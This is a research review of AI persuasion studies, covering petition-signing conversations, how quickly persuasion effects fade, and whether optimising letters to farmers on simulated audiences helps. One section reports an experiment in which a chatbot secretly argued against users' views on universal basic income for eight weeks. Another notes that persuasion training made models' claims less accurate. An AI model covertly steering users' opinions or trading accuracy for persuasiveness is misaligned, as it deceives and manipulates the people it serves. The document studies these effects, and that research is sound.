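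How much AI helps a petition can depend heavily on the format. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report that conversations with AI about real petitions raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, in work involving 14,779 people. But Change.org's writing tool, which helped petitioners write a page that visitors could ignore, had improved no outcomes.

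The same work on political action found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations dense with information did less to get people to act. Optimising a letter for its effect on simulated beliefs could therefore miss the version that gets people to return the form.

Most of the effect on opinion also faded. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

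### Why nudges could not have forecast this

The average nudge in the government trials added 1.4 percentage points, and even the uncorrected average in journals was 8.7. Discounting either figure could not yield a 20-point rise in petition signing, because both are already lower than that. The nudge studies mostly tested brief messages and small changes in presentation, so they provide no evidence about a conversation partner who answers objections for 15 minutes.

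In a conversation, the model can find out why a farmer hesitates and discuss that particular worry, such as thistles, whereas the writer of a letter has to guess the objection or list them all. A conversation can also supply more facts than anyone would print in a letter. Everyone in these experiments had also agreed to take part, while the results of government trials include people who threw the letter away.

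Researchers disagree about how much back-and-forth conversation itself adds to persuasion. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes work in which long conversations and highly customised messages did no better than one basic argument. Hölbling and colleagues found no clear difference between conversations and single messages when they looked at format alone. The difference became large when they also adjusted for language model and topic, but they warn that a statistical model with so many factors and only 12 effects may be fitting noise.

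If Petrova's example is typical, a good letter could have most of the effect of a conversation, provided that farmers read it as closely as a paid participant does. Getting them to read it that closely is the main difficulty.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who did not have to discuss the topic. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it, starting with an initial four-week period. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, while the others had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

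| | Covert, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The second row gives shifts in percentage points towards the side that the chatbot argued. Measured in standard deviations, the covert effect was 0.09 times the open one. Because the same study measured both effects on the same issue, we can see roughly where the difference arose.

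Limited exposure was part of the reason. The team had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page, and the share rose to 60 percent. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard it because of the instructions, still only 0.19 times the effect of an open conversation. The two losses multiply:

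0.51 (heard the argument) × 0.19 (weaker effect when heard) ≈ 0.10

So poor exposure halved the effect, and the weakness of each encounter cut what remained by four fifths. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition did not make up for this. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

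More forceful instructions might have worked better, but they might also have driven users away. Even with the restrained instructions, people were more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The trial's simulated test also overestimated how often the model would raise basic income in live use. Velez and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the secret instructions, scoring them on how often and how naturally the model raised the topic and on balance between the two sides, but not on persuasion. They then tested the instructions by replaying the opening messages of real conversations to the model. On 100 new opening messages, the model raised basic income 30 percent of the time when instructed to argue for it and 23 percent when instructed to argue against it. The live figure was 3.4 percent, about an eighth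 of the simulated rate. The model had behaved as instructed, but the test messages were unrepresentative. In the weeks they came from, the team had paid participants to do tasks such as researching economic data, which probably created more chances to raise the topic than ordinary use.

An office can make the same mistake by testing a letter only on simulated farmers who read it. Suppose the letter links to a chatbot, and talking to the chatbot raises sign-up by 20 percentage points. If 2 percent of 10,000 farmers use the chatbot, the office gains 40 sign-ups. A plain letter that raises sign-up by 0.6 points across all 10,000 gains 60.

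Noels and colleagues describe an estimate that chatbots are about as persuasive per person as video adverts made by humans, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot limits their use. This cost also matters when assessing misuse, because a campaign that can persuade 21 in 100 people who agree to a conversation still has to find people who will agree.

### Optimised messages against unoptimised ones

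The experiments on conversation don't show whether optimising a message on a simulated audience makes it work better on people. Testing that requires giving people both optimised and unoptimised messages. El and Zou did this with their sales pitches, but measured only stated preferences. No published study appears to have sent messages optimised on a simulated audience and unoptimised messages to separate groups, then measured what people did.

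Several studies come close. The table shows what each team optimised against and what it then tested.

| Study | Optimised against | Tested on | Unoptimised text for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Simulated shoppers | People's stated preferences | Yes |
| Doudkin and colleagues | Simulated conversations | People's attitudes and intentions | No |
| Cheng and You | A simulated receiver | Other simulated receivers | Yes |
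| Jiang and colleagues | Recorded clicks | Real clicks | Yes |

Doudkin and colleagues did not test the losing strategies on people, so we can't tell whether the simulated selection helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

Models trained to persuade simulated listeners are often tested only on other models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) presents a training method for long conversations and reports that the trained persuader also works on models that were not used in training. The small model that Cheng and You trained was less persuasive than leading models without that training, so an office might gain more by asking a better model for a first draft than by optimising a weaker model's letters. Neither result shows how people would respond, and conversations may be especially hard to simulate. Moore and colleagues found that people's beliefs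 changed during a conversation in two distinct patterns, which ordinary prompted models did not reproduce.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence for optimisation, from tests of 19 models on 76,977 people. Extra training in persuasion, given to some of the models, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

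*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes this training as a form of best-of sampling, in which the persuader drafts several replies and a second trained model picks one. The second model acts as a simulated audience. Its training data matters a great deal, because it can learn about real people from conversations labelled with how much each listener's opinion changed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues withhold most of their transcripts partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. A second model trained on such records is more like Meta's scoring model, which was trained on clicks, than like a simulated farmer persona.

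The missing test would need many farmers. If an unoptimised letter brings in 20 percent of them and the optimised version brings in 21 percent, a trial needs about 25,000 farmers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The office has 10,000 in total. It could more easily detect the difference between sending a letter and sending none, but that comparison would not show whether the optimisation helped.
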